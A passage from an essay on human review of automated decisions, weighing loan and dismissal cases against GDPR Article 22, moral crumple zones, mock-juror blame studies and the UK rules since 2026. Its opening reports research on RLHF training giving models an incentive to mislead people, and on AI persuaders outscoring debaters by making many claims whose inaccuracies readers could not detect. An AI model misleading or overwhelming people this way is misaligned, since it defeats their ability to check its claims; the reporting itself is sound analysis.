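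These figures are now in doubt. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reported major bugs in the code that made the training unrealistic and especially easy for a model to exploit. When they corrected one of the experiments, they found no support for the original claims. They don't dispute that training a model on human approval gives it an incentive to mislead people. That incentive is still a good reason for caution, but the size of its effect in ordinary training is unknown.

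*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides stronger evidence that people struggle to resist an AI's arguments. In four experiments with 6,923 people, AI models and human persuaders tried by text message to change people's views on British political issues or to get them to donate to charity. The human persuaders included champion debaters, who chose the issues, prepared for about eight hours and could win up to £1,000. The models still moved opinion 4.6 points further than the debaters did on a 100-point scale. The debaters did not close the gap after practising against the AI that had beaten them.

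The models seem to have been more persuasive because they said more. They wrote 294 words per message on average, compared with 54 for the debaters, and made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited the AI to the length and speed of human messages, it made about 12 claims and did no better than the coached debaters. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. People could barely tell when their partner was making false claims, and they felt they had learned as much from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones.

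Hackenburg and colleagues did not test reviewers. Their participants gave opinions on policies, where there is no correct answer, or decided how much of a £1 bonus to give away. They had no file to consult and no duty to a third person, and the researchers had instructed the models to persuade them. An explanation of a credit decision has a different purpose, and a professional with the documents in front of her may be harder to sway. The effect on opinions also shrank from 12.9 to 1.9 points when the researchers asked again five to ten months later, but this does little to help an applicant, because the reviewer decides on the day she reads the explanation.

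The results do suggest a simple precaution. A bank could limit an explanation or a critique to two or three facts, each with a link to its source document. Tom would then have time to check them all, which he couldn't do with 37. He would lose some information, and none of these experiments tested whether reviewers catch more errors with such short explanations.

### Whose assessment is it?

Suppose the bank's critic objects to a refusal because the applicant's letter shows that she has just sold her house and repaid her debts. Tom reverses the refusal and records the critic's reason. Under the regulators' criteria, the assessment could be either Tom's or the machine's.

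It can be argued that the machine made the decision, because one automated output recommended refusal, another recommended approval, and Tom switched from the first to the second. If he never opened the letter, he contributed no more than Ines does when she clicks "confirm". The UK regulator took much the same view of many recruitment tools that employers had described as decision support. According to the law firm Wiggin, its draft guidance also proposes a broad meaning for "decision", so a critic's verdict that settles a case might count as one. The Austrian judges disregarded a "purely formal" separation between a calculation and the act that follows it, so splitting the calculation between two AI models would be unlikely to change their view.

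The case for calling the decision Tom's is that the UK test is about a person's part in taking the decision, not who first thought of the reason. A judge who adopts a barrister's argument has still decided the case. If Tom opens the letter, checks the critic's claim against it and considers whether the sale changes the applicant's ability to repay, he has used his authority and looked at the relevant data before the decision took effect. He may understand the case better than he would have without the critic.

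The second answer is better when Tom really does this work, but it covers only the files he works on. In the earlier example, the critic flagged 106 of 1,000 outputs. If Tom reads only those, no person has considered the other 894 applicants, including 20 for whom the critic missed the system's error. The UK regulator expects a reviewer to apply its criteria to every decision, so the bank would still need an exception or safeguards for the files the critic did not flag.

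For the files Tom does read, the objections he rejected would be the bank's best evidence that he used his own judgment. If the record shows that he turned down 68 unfounded objections and noted what he found in the documents each time, he was plainly not just passing on the critic's opinion. That evidence will become scarcer as critics improve. Once a critic's objections are right more often than Tom's verdicts on them, he has as good a reason to accept them all as he had for accepting the system's outputs.

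## The moral crumple zone: blame without control

A reviewer who has little power to improve a system's decisions may still be blamed when one of them goes wrong. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, named this position after the part of a car's body that collapses in a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone is a person who bears the moral and legal responsibility when an automated system fails. This protects the technology's reputation instead of the person nearest to it.

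A moral crumple zone has three features. A person has nominal control over a system, which makes her an obvious candidate for blame. She has little real control, because she lacks the information, time or authority to prevent a failure. And when the system fails, the blame falls on her, while the people who designed, bought or managed it escape most of it. A bank employee who confirms loan refusals clearly has nominal control, but it is less clear whether the other two features apply to her.

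### Operators and pilots

In March 1979, a reactor at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Workers trying to clear a clogged pipe accidentally stopped the flow of cooling water, and the reactor shut itself down as designed. But a relief valve jammed open, and water drained out of the reactor. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so the operators had to infer it from another tank. Because that tank stayed full, they concluded that there was too much water. They switched off the backup pumps that had started automatically, and more than a third of the core melted.

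The operators made a serious mistake, and newspapers blamed the accident on human error. The presidential commission wrote that "except for human failures" it would have been a minor incident. Elish does not deny the mistake, but she points out that other people made mistakes too. Managers had known for weeks that the pipe was causing trouble and had kept the reactor running. They had also let workers cut corners on valve tests, and the designers had left out a gauge that the operators needed.

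Her second case is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 on its way from Brazil to France, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, so the autopilot handed control to the pilots. One of them raised the nose when he should have lowered it, and the plane stalled. Another tried to lower it, but neither knew what the other was doing because the controls didn't show it. The two junior pilots had spent most of their flying hours monitoring automated planes like this one.

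French investigators listed training and the plane's feedback to the crew among the causes. American news reports focused on the pilots and mentioned further down that Airbus knew about the icing and had begun replacing the sensors, though not yet on this plane. Elish contrasts this with a 1986 newspaper article about an earlier Airbus, in which an expert promised that its computers would protect passengers from "any dumb moves by the pilot". People treated the automation as superior to the pilots until it failed, and then expected the pilots to do better than the automation.

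Certification made this worse. Regulators count an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over, and US rules make the pilot in command "directly responsible" for the aircraft. An autopilot that hands over in time has therefore worked by definition, which leaves only the pilot to blame. Elish does not oppose automation, which she accepts has made flying much safer. Similarly, a bank could be right to use a system that outperforms its staff and still treat them unfairly by blaming them when the system errs.

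Not every accident with a machine produces a moral crumple zone. In the mid-1980s, the Therac-25 radiation therapy machine gave six patients massive overdoses, and most of the blame went to its manufacturer. The technicians could not have seen that anything was wrong, and the software had plainly malfunctioned. The overdoses were also discovered slowly, so investigators had found the fault before the public heard about it. Elish expects moral crumple zones to form mainly after a sudden, highly publicised accident.

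### The safety driver in Tempe

On 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez, the safety driver, was at the wheel to monitor the system and take over in an emergency. Soon afterwards, the police chief told a reporter that Uber was probably not at fault but did not rule out charges against the driver.

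According to Elish, a preliminary report by the US transport safety board stated that the car's software had not recognised Herzberg as a pedestrian. The car, a Volvo, also had an automatic braking system that would probably have stopped it in time, but this was disabled whenever Uber's software was driving.

Prosecutors charged Vasquez in 2020 with negligent homicide (Shepardson, Reuters), which carried at least a year in prison (ABC15). Prosecutors said she had been streaming a television show on her phone (Fox 29, *Driver in deadly Tempe Uber crash pleads guilty to endangerment*). In July 2023, she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation (Newsday, 2023).

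Vasquez had more control than the pilots of Flight 447, because she could have watched the road. *What's my role?* (2024), an analysis of responsibility for the crash, blames her for not watching it and for intervening too late, but also holds Uber's self-driving division responsible for its poor safety culture. Staff were under pressure to deliver because they feared for the organisation's survival, and managers discouraged them from raising safety concerns. The division did not check whether the driver was paying attention, because it underestimated how easily people stop watching a system they trust.

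The Vasquez case fits the concept only in part. A person can be a moral crumple zone without being innocent, but their share of the blame must be out of proportion to their share of the control. Vasquez deserved some blame, and she was the one who faced a criminal charge. Uber chose to give her a job that people are known to do badly.

### Scapegoats, responsibility gaps and meaningful human control

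People scapegoat someone to divert attention from themselves, whether or not a machine is involved. A moral crumple zone can form without that intention, for example because regulators certify the machine and not the person's interaction with it, or because journalists report the last thing somebody did. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (2023) adds that an operator's failure to intervene is the cause observers notice most easily, and that she is often the easiest person to sue. It calls someone who takes on legal liability in this way a "liability sink".

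In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias described a different problem, which he called a responsibility gap. A machine that learns from experience may do something that neither its maker nor its operator could have predicted or prevented, and Matthias argued that nobody can then fairly be blamed. In a moral crumple zone, by contrast, other people deserve blame and are not getting it. A responsibility gap can lead to a moral crumple zone, since people who dislike having nobody to blame may blame the nearest operator. But when a bank wrongly refuses a loan, there is rarely a real gap, because somebody at the bank chose the system, approved the tests and set the cutoff for lending.

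"Meaningful human control" is a standard meant to prevent both problems. It became popular in the debate about autonomous weapons, but there is no consensus on what it requires, as Ben Green notes in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021). In 2018, the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions. The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the relevant reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts around it. The tracing condition requires at least one person involved in designing or operating the system to understand what it can do and to recognise that others may rightly hold her responsible for its effects.

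Neither condition requires anyone to review individual cases. A bank could meet both without a reviewer if its system refused loans for reasons the bank endorsed and a head of credit who understood the system took responsibility for the refusals. Under Article 22, those refusals would still count as solely automated. Conversely, the bank could hire Tom, the loan reviewer, to read every file and still fail the tracing condition if he did not understand the system and nobody else took responsibility for it. Meaningful human involvement, the legal standard, concerns a person's part in a particular decision, whereas meaningful human control concerns the whole arrangement of people and system.

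### Two mistakes a loan employee can make

A loan employee can confirm the system's wrong refusal, or override a correct one and lend to someone who then defaults. *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (2018) calls the same two mistakes in self-driving cars a missed intervention and a bad intervention. Prosecutors charged Vasquez over a missed intervention, while the operators at Three Mile Island made a bad one.

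Suppose Ines, who clicks "confirm" without opening the files, lets through a refusal based on another customer's debts. The applicant complains, and the bank replies that an employee should have noticed. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) describes the same shift of blame in hospitals, where a chatbot recommends medicines that should not be taken together and the blame goes to the nurse whose job has become catching its mistakes. Whether Ines deserves the blame depends on how much real control she had. If she had 40 files a day and access to the applicant's documents, she could have found the error, so she is not a moral crumple zone. If she had 400 files a day, she could not have found it, and the manager who set her workload deserves most of the blame.

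If the system has only overestimated the applicant's risk, Ines is unlikely to hear about it, because nobody finds out whether a refused applicant would have repaid.

A bad intervention is much easier to see. When Tom overrides a refusal and the borrower defaults, the bank loses money, and its records show that Tom approved a loan the system advised against. The better the system, the more often Tom's overrides will end this way when he acts on his own impression. The table assumes, as before, that Tom is right on 80 per cent of files and that his errors are independent of the system's.

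| System's accuracy | Files on which Tom disagrees, per 1,000 | Share of those on which the system is right |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 320 | 50% |
| 90% | 260 | 69% |
| 95% | 230 | 83% |
| 99% | 206 | 96% |

An override is as likely to be right as wrong with the weakest system, but with the strongest, 96 of every 100 overrides would be mistakes. If Tom instead confirms every output, his error rate falls from 20 per cent to 1 per cent as the system improves, and every error he makes is one the system made first.

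Even a well-founded override can look bad afterwards. Suppose Tom overrides 20 refusals because the files contained other people's debts, and each applicant has an ordinary 5 per cent risk of default. The chance that at least one defaults is about 64 per cent. A manager who looks into the default may see only that Tom overrode the system's refusal, unless he wrote down what he had found.

This gives an employee a reason, unrelated to accuracy, to confirm the AI's decision. Unlike Tom, an employee who defers because she fears the consequences might let through even a refusal based on a stranger's debts.

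### How mock jurors judge doctors

The best evidence on blame comes from medicine, where researchers have asked the public to judge doctors who followed or rejected an AI system's advice. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) had 2,000 American adults each read about a doctor treating a woman with ovarian cancer. An AI system recommended either the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug or one five times as high, and the doctor accepted or rejected the advice. The patient was harmed in every version, so the doctor had either followed a wrong recommendation or overridden a right one, the same two mistakes as in the loan employee's case.

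Participants rated how reasonable the doctor's decision was on a scale from 1 to 7. Accepting wrong advice scored 5.77 if the advice was for the standard dose and 5.09 if it was for the unusual one. Rejecting right advice scored 3.87 if the AI had recommended the standard dose and 4.55 if it had recommended the unusual one. So people judged both kinds of rejection more harshly than both kinds of acceptance, even when the doctor had turned down a very high dose in favour of the standard one.

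Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment in the United States and extended it to Germany. They included German doctors as well as laypeople because German courts rely heavily on medical experts they appoint. The table shows the average ratings when the AI recommended the standard dose.

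| Participants | Doctor accepted the advice | Doctor rejected the advice |
|---|---|---|
| US adults, 2020 (Tobia and colleagues) | 5.77 | 3.87 |
| US adults, 2023 | 5.45 | 4.74 |
| German adults, 2023 | 5.24 | 4.73 |
| German doctors, 2023–24 | 6.03 | 5.31 |

Every group thought less of the doctor who rejected the advice. When the AI recommended the unusual dose, the three later groups rated accepting and rejecting it about the same, so rejecting it still did not help the doctor. The gap among Americans was much smaller in 2023 than in 2020. People may have become less impressed by AI, but the two studies recruited participants through different companies, which could also explain some of the change. On average, all three later groups rated rejecting the advice above the midpoint of the scale, so most of these participants probably did not think the doctor had been negligent.

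A study of hypothetical lawsuits against radiologists shows how much depends on what jurors know about the AI system. *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?*, an article on the radiology news site AuntMinnie, describes two cases, with 652 and 682 participants. In the first, a radiologist missed a brain bleed, and 56.3 per cent of participants sided with the patient when no AI was involved. When an AI had also missed the bleed, 50 per cent did, a difference that could be due to chance. When the AI had found it, 72.9 per cent did. In the second case, over a missed cancer, the corresponding figures were 65.2, 63.5 and 78.7 per cent.

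Some participants also learned the AI's error rate. When they heard that only 1 per cent of its all-clears were wrong, the share siding with the patient over a bleed that both the radiologist and the AI had missed fell from 50 to 34 per cent. When they heard that half of its alarms were false, the share blaming a radiologist who had dismissed a correct alarm fell from 72.9 to 48.8 per cent. The effects in the cancer case were in the same direction but smaller. Michael Bernstein, the lead author, said in Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) that people tend to think of AI as "magic" that gets everything right.

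These results support the idea that a better system makes disagreement riskier. Participants forgave a radiologist who made the same mistake as a system whose all-clears were very reliable, and one who ignored a system whose alarms were unreliable. They would presumably have been harder on a radiologist who ignored a system that rarely raised false alarms, but the study did not test this.

A reviewer can reduce the blame by visibly taking more care. Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI* describes a later experiment in which nearly 300 mock jurors considered another missed brain bleed that an AI had flagged. About 75 per cent faulted a radiologist who had read the scan once, after the AI flagged it, and 53 per cent faulted one who had read it twice, although the mistake and the harm to the patient were the same. According to AJMC (2026), it is not known whether a second reading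 would also reduce the blame when the AI misses the abnormality.

None of these participants heard expert witnesses or discussed the case with other jurors, as a real jury would. The studies show that people sympathize less with a doctor who rejects correct advice. But because participants judged only the doctor, the studies can't show whether the hospital or the software company escapes blame as a result, which is the third feature of a moral crumple zone.

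### Whether blame reaches a bank's reviewer

The GDPR holds the organisation legally responsible. Data protection authorities fine controllers, and a person harmed by an unlawful decision claims compensation from the controller or from a firm processing data for it. Article 22 doesn't make an employee liable for confirming a wrong refusal. When the Dutch regulator found that nobody had reviewed the deactivation of Uber drivers' accounts, it fined the company. In this respect the law works against a moral crumple zone, because the bank, not Ines, is in breach when a review is empty.

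The bank can still shift the blame to its own staff. After a faulty facial recognition match led Detroit police to arrest an innocent Black man, the police chief blamed "sloppy, sloppy investigative work", and the detective and his commanding officer were disciplined. Green, who recounts the case, adds that the three companies behind the technology had also blamed its users. He accepts that the officers could have investigated more thoroughly. But the chief, who denied that facial recognition had failed, had himself admitted that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time. That error rate gave the officers good reason to check the match, and it gave the people who chose the system even more reason not to use it.

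Detroit is a single case from American policing. The case of the Polish employment advisers shows that the prospect of discipline can also keep reviewers from overriding a system, which is the act the mock jurors judged most harshly.

Doctors face a much greater risk of professional liability than loan employees, because a patient can sue a radiologist for malpractice, while a refused applicant would normally sue the bank. The juror studies are therefore weak evidence of whether a court would hold a loan employee liable. They are more useful as a hint of how a manager might react to a default, although a manager who has seen the system's error rates may be more understanding than a juror who has not.

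Damage to an employee's reputation is also unlikely in lending. A wrong refusal is private and may never come to light, and if it does, the customer usually knows only the name of the bank. In this respect, lending is closer to the Therac-25 accidents than to a plane crash. The risk to the reviewer's reputation is greater in child welfare. If a hotline worker follows a low risk score and a child is then badly hurt, reporters will want to know who decided not to investigate. Being blamed for something one could not control can also do psychological harm. *Bad, mad, and cooked* (2022), about soldiers who work with AI systems, calls this a moral injury and warns that operators may feel like "a cog in the machine".

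A reviewer can protect the bank even if nobody ever blames her. If the bank persuades a court that her involvement was meaningful, Article 22 does not apply to the decision. Uber tried this defence in Amsterdam when it argued that two employees had made each decision to deactivate a driver.

### Green's case against oversight rules

Green examined 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents from around the world, including the GDPR, that call for human oversight of algorithms in government. He argues that the evidence shows people cannot reliably do the checking these policies require. As a result, he says, the policies make flawed systems look safe and shift responsibility from the leaders and companies that chose a system to the frontline staff who use it.

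In his view, this lets an organisation promote a system as better than people and, when critics object, reply that people check the results. The Austrian employment service praised its job-seeker model for its objectivity and precision, but also called it a mere "second opinion". An organisation can credit the system for good results and blame whoever was using it for bad ones.

Green finds a contradiction in a 2016 judgment by the Wisconsin Supreme Court, which allowed judges to consult a risk score called COMPAS when sentencing, as long as it did not determine the sentence. The court upheld Eric Loomis's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. But a score that never changes a sentence cannot improve sentencing. The SCHUFA ruling puts a bank in a similar position. The bank buys an accurate system so that its employees will rely on it, but if they draw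 strongly on its score, the score itself may count as the decision.

Green's claim that people cannot oversee algorithms is too sweeping. The hotline workers in Allegheny County noticed many scores that were far too low, and the judges in Dane County were right to resist a harsh tool. But the study of east coast bail judges, which appeared after his article, supports him, since most of their overrides made the results worse. Green says that how much oversight could improve is an open empirical question. He mentions asking people for their own decision before they see the system's, and giving them information instead of a recommendation, as possible improvements. He doesn't want algorithms to decide alone, and would instead make agencies justify a system publicly before adopting it.

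He also argues that better oversight would not solve the problem. If a police force should not be using facial recognition at all, a careful reviewer who caught every false match would only make the technology easier to defend. This is convincing where people object to a system's purpose, but few people object to a bank estimating who will repay. His argument about responsibility is stronger in the bank's case. Even if its reviewers were excellent, its managers would still have decided which system to buy, how many files each reviewer gets and how much risk to accept.

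European law already answers part of this. It holds the bank liable and doesn't accept an employee's click as proof of a real decision. It doesn't settle how the bank should divide responsibility among its own staff. Ines could fairly be held responsible for not opening a file she had time to read, and Tom for an override based on a hunch. But if the system underestimates everyone with a short credit history, neither of them could have seen that from the files they were given, and the blame belongs to the people who tested the system and approved its use.

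## Reasons for human involvement other than accuracy, and the rules they support

Even if a reviewer predicts less accurately than the AI system, she can still usefully correct the facts in the file, listen to the person concerned, judge the case on its own merits, show mercy, or answer for the decision afterwards, none of which depends on prediction. Most of these reasons for involving a person are weak when a bank refuses a loan but strong when an employer dismisses someone, so a single legal rule will probably suit one of the two decisions badly.

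Suppose Lena works in a warehouse where software tracks attendance, speed and missing stock. The software recommends dismissing her, and her manager, Joan, has to decide. The employer believes the software is better than its managers at identifying workers who should be dismissed.

### Correcting the facts and hearing the person

Correcting wrong or missing facts doesn't require better judgement than the system's, as the Allegheny County hotline showed. If Tom, the loan reviewer, finds another customer's debts in an applicant's file, he can remove them and run the system again. The system may then approve the loan or refuse it again, without Tom judging her chances of repaying. He needs to see the data the system used, know what it did not receive, and have the power to correct the record before the refusal goes out.

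A better system can take over part of this job, such as comparing every applicant's bank statements with her declared income, without getting tired. But it can't check a fact that nobody has given it, and the applicant is the person most likely to know that fact. A bank could send the data it used to each applicant it refuses and ask her to point out mistakes. She knows whether she ever had a particular credit card, and she has more reason to check than Tom does.

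Hearing the person is another way to collect facts, but it also has a value that doesn't depend on the result, as the European Commission recognised in 1990 when drafting Article 22's predecessor. Someone who stands to lose her job gets to speak to a person whose mind she might change. Joan therefore has to listen to Lena before she decides or signs the letter, be willing to decide differently, and respond to what Lena tells her.

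Employment law recognised this long before employers had such software. The International Labour Organization's 1982 convention on termination of employment normally bars employers from dismissing a worker for her conduct or performance before she has had a chance to defend herself against the allegations, but no comparable rule protects people applying for bank loans.

A chatbot could take Lena's statement at midnight in her first language, ask sensible questions and reply to every point. It might do this better than an overworked manager, and some people would tell it things they would never tell their boss. That may be enough for collecting facts, but probably not for showing respect, because part of what Lena is owed is that somebody with power over her has to face her and consider what she says. A person who wants to borrow €2,000 would probably prefer a quick answer to a hearing, but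 few people would be content to argue for their job with a chatbot.

### Judging an individual case

In *Human Judgment in Algorithmic Loops* (2020), Reuben Binns, an Oxford researcher in computing and law, gives a reason for human involvement that would still apply if AI became more accurate. The reason is individual justice, the idea that a decision-maker should assess each case on its own merits, without comparing it with earlier cases or generalising from them. Predictive systems work by generalising. A lending system, for example, might recommend refusing an applicant because people with similar incomes and debts defaulted. More data makes that group smaller, but the prediction about her is still based on the group. Binns concludes that only human judgement can serve individual justice.

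To do this, the reviewer has to consider the case without taking the system's output as her starting point. She also has to be free to give weight to something nobody thought of when the system was built, and to explain her conclusion by reference to this person.

The standard objection is that people generalise too. When Tom trusts an applicant because she has a steady job, he is relying on how earlier borrowers with steady jobs behaved. In lending it is hard to see what else he could do, since he has to predict whether she will repay, and the evidence for that is how she and others have behaved in the past. If individual justice forbids such comparisons altogether, neither Tom nor the system can provide it.

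It makes much more sense when the question is what somebody did. In 1977 the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen imagined a rodeo with 1,000 spectators, of whom only 499 had paid. Any one spectator is slightly more likely than not to have sneaked in, yet almost nobody thinks the organiser should win a lawsuit against a spectator on that evidence alone.

A much higher probability doesn't remove the problem. Suppose cameras show that 95 of the 100 people on Lena's night shift stole a parcel, but their faces are hidden. If the employer dismissed the whole shift, it would be right 95 per cent of the time, as often as the bank's system is. It would still wrong Lena, even if she was one of the thieves, because it would have no evidence about her in particular. A bank that refuses everyone with an estimated default risk of 30 per cent turns away 70 people who would have repaid for every 30 who would not.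 People tolerate this partly because a refusal doesn't accuse the applicant of anything and she can try another bank.

The night shift example shows that Lena's employer needs evidence about her, but not that a person has to assess it. Software that recognised her in the footage would have that evidence. A language model can also read one worker's explanation and discuss it in detail, which the scoring systems Binns was mainly concerned with could not do. It is unclear whether such a model really considers her case or only applies patterns from millions of others, and someone could ask much the same about Joan. Binns's argument is therefore stronger against deciding by score than against machines in general.

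Individual judgement also reduces consistency. If Joan and a colleague each consider their cases purely on the merits, two workers who did the same thing may get different results, and the one who loses her job is unlikely to feel she was treated more justly.

### Mercy, and answering for the decision

Mercy means treating someone better than the rule or the prediction warrants. Suppose the software is right that Lena broke the attendance rules and will probably break them again. Joan may still keep her on because she has worked there for twenty years and her husband died in the spring. She isn't correcting the software, so its accuracy doesn't count against her decision. But she needs the authority to set the rule aside and an employer who won't punish her if Lena is late again.

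An employer could program the software to be more lenient with bereaved workers. Many of them would get the same benefit, and more evenly, because managers tend to be kinder to people they like or who tell their story well. The Kentucky bail judges showed how unequal discretion can be. But a programmed exception is still a rule, and it covers only the hardships its designers thought of, so other unusual cases will need a person who can go beyond it.

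There is much less room for mercy in lending. Under the EU's newer consumer credit directive, a lender may grant credit only if its assessment indicates that the borrower is likely to repay as agreed. If Tom lends out of sympathy to someone who can't afford the loan, she may end up worse off than if he had refused. He could show mercy to existing customers, for example by giving one who has fallen ill another three months to pay, but that is a separate decision from whether to lend.

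The last purpose of human involvement is to have somebody answer for the decision. Joan can do this only if she understood the grounds and could have decided otherwise. Without that control, she would be in Elish's moral crumple zone. A more accurate system makes it harder for a reviewer to answer for the decision. If Tom confirms a refusal because the system is usually right, he can honestly tell the applicant only that the bank's tests were good and that he followed the output. He would have to give every applicant the same answer, and the head of credit, who approved the tests and set the cutoff, can give it with more authority.

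Joan's answer would be about Lena. She can explain why she didn't believe the story about the bus, or why a final warning wasn't enough. Requiring a person to make the decision also gives workers some protection against their employer, because a manager may refuse to dismiss 200 people on grounds she finds indefensible, which software won't do. This protection is unreliable, since managers usually do as they are told, but it doesn't require them to be more accurate than the software.

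### The case for a well-calibrated machine

In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), which is mainly about decisions by the state, the American law professor Aziz Huq argues that people have no general right to a human decision. He finds that none of four possible justifications supports one: people might be more accurate across the whole population, those affected might have an interest in taking part and being given reasons, machine decisions might not be reasoned or individual enough, and machine decisions might harm other people. He thinks the limits on machine decisions should come from what predictive tools can technically do. Within those limits, he thinks people should have a right, enforceable in court, to a "well-calibrated machine decision", which he considers usually the best way to deal with concerns about due process, privacy and discrimination.

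In statistics, a system is calibrated if its estimates match what happens. If it estimates a 20 per cent risk of default for each of 100 applicants, about 20 should default, and this should also be true among, say, recent immigrants. Huq's idea is attractive because it puts the duty on the organisation that can meet it. The experiment on discrimination gives some support to this approach, since choosing a fairer system reduced gender bias more than having people oversee a biased one.

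Calibration alone would be too weak a standard, though. If five in every 100 borrowers default, a program that gave everyone a risk of 5 per cent would be perfectly calibrated but wouldn't distinguish between applicants. The right Huq proposes has to include accuracy too, and his concern with due process suggests that he would also want the facts in the file to be correct.

An applicant can't check calibration from her own case. If her estimated risk is 30 per cent, she can't show that the estimate was wrong, whether she would have repaid or not. Only someone with thousands of results could do that, so in practice regulators and expert witnesses would have to enforce the right for her.

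Lena's shift shows the limit of Huq's argument. A system that gave each of the 100 workers a 95 per cent probability of theft would be perfectly calibrated. Huq could reply that due process requires evidence about each worker and that a well-designed machine would look for it. That is a good answer about proof, but even when the proof is sound, Lena may still ask to be spared or want the person ending her job to tell her why. His argument is much more persuasive for the bank, where the applicant mainly needs a correct file and a good prediction.

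### Four possible rules

Lawmakers can keep exempting decisions from Article 22 when a person reviews each case, or they can treat those decisions as automated and require safeguards. They can also have people supervise the system instead of its individual outputs, or reserve some decisions for people however accurate the system is.

Keeping case review is a poor choice for the bank if its system is much better than its staff. Tom should then nearly always defer, for the reasons given earlier, and if he does, the score may count as the decision anyway under the SCHUFA ruling. If a bank refuses 100,000 applications a year, spending ten minutes reviewing each would also take about 16,700 hours, the work of roughly ten full-time employees. If one file in 100 contains a mistake that a careful reader would spot, those employees could find up to 1,000 mistakes a year.

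If the bank treats the refusals as automated, an employee looks only at the cases of applicants who ask. Suppose 3,000 ask and each case takes an hour. If they include half of the people with a mistake in their file, the bank finds 500 mistakes in 3,000 hours, or one every six hours instead of one every 17. But the other 500 people never get their loan or learn why, and they are probably the ones who know least about their rights. Sending everyone the data behind the refusal should reduce that number.

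The bank also gains less from case review than it used to. Since 20 November 2026, national laws have had to include the consumer credit directive's broader right to human intervention, so a bank that proves its employees made the decision must still offer to explain and review it.

The same comparison gives the opposite result in Lena's case. A warehouse that dismisses 20 people a year can easily spend a day on each. Joan has to investigate and hold a meeting anyway, and she knows things about the shift that aren't in the software's data. Treating the dismissal as automated would also be legally awkward. The employer would have to argue that ending a contract is necessary for performing it, or that Lena freely consented, which is hard to believe when her employer is asking. A review after the dismissal would begin when her wages had already stopped.

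Supervising the system means testing it before use, choosing the cutoff, checking results for each group of applicants and having the power to stop it. People can do the most good in lending through this kind of supervision. Managers can see when the system refuses too many people with short credit histories, which Tom can't see from one file, and they can suspend it when a large local employer closes. Supervision doesn't satisfy Article 22, because nobody has considered the individual applicant, so the bank would need the safeguards as well.

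The EU's AI Act already requires much of this supervision for systems it classes as high-risk, which include most credit scoring and software used to decide on dismissals. However, the EU has postponed these duties by 16 months, to December 2027. *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover*, an article by the German news site Netzpolitik, mentions the postponement in reporting on a study for the European Trade Union Institute. In the study, Aida Ponce Del Castillo and Thomas le Bonniec argue that workers could have fewer safeguards before a system affects them and, if the EU also changes the GDPR, more difficulty finding out afterwards what happened.

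System-level testing can't help Lena much, because nobody can check which dismissals were correct the way a bank can check which loans were repaid. Even if an independent panel reviewed a year's 20 dismissals and agreed with 19, the software's true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 75 to nearly 100 per cent. Her employer will therefore rarely have good evidence for believing that the software makes better decisions than its managers.

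The idea of reserving some decisions for humans, however accurate the AI is, goes back at least to France's 1978 rule for its courts. In the earlier lending example, though, banning the system would mean wrong decisions for about 150 more applicants in every 1,000, and the reasons for human involvement in lending are too weak to justify that.

For dismissals, the EU has partly adopted such a rule. Its 2024 directive on platform work, which member states had to write into national law by 2 December 2026, requires a human to make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate the account of someone who works through a digital platform. It also protects people who oversee automated decisions from being dismissed or disciplined for doing that job, a protection that would have helped the Polish employment advisers.

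Yet a human being can take a decision by clicking "confirm", so the rule is useless without the regulators' criteria for a real review. An employer could also have the software give Joan the attendance record and the stock figures without a recommendation, which would leave her nothing to approve. This would add little work for 20 dismissals a year, but for 100,000 loans the bank would lose most of the benefit of the system.

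So safeguards combined with supervision of the system seem best for loans, and a human decision seems best for dismissals. Case review comes out worst for loans, although it is the option Article 22 rewards.

### The British rules since February 2026

Britain has moved furthest towards treating decisions as automated and adding safeguards. Articles 22A to 22D of the UK GDPR, in force since February 2026, let organisations take most significant decisions by machine alone, on any ordinary legal basis.

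Article 22B keeps two restrictions on solely automated significant decisions. The first covers decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records. These are allowed only if the person explicitly consents, or if the decision is both necessary for a contract or required or authorised by law, and justified by a substantial public interest. The second applies when the organisation relies on "recognised legitimate interests", a new legal basis for purposes such as preventing crime or protecting vulnerable people.

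Under the safeguards in Article 22C, the organisation must tell people about the automated decisions it has taken about them, and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the decisions. Article 22D allows the government to make regulations that settle whether a particular kind of review counts as meaningful, or that add to the safeguards. The power to settle what counts as meaningful could give businesses the certainty they want, but it could also let a minister declare a minimal review sufficient.

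This lets the bank automate refusals openly, without having to argue that a contract makes them necessary, so it has little reason to pay Ines to click "confirm". It may still be tempted to claim that she made the decisions to avoid the safeguards, but they are much less of a burden than the old prohibition was.

The result is less satisfactory for Lena. If the software counts her sick days, it probably uses health data, so the restriction on sensitive data would apply. If it uses only speed and stock figures, the data protection rules allow her employer to dismiss her by machine and hear her side afterwards. She would then have to rely on employment law, which separately calls for a fair procedure. The British rules depend on the type of data, although the strongest reasons for a human decision depend on what is at stake and whether the decision judges her conduct.

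### The Commission's proposal for the EU

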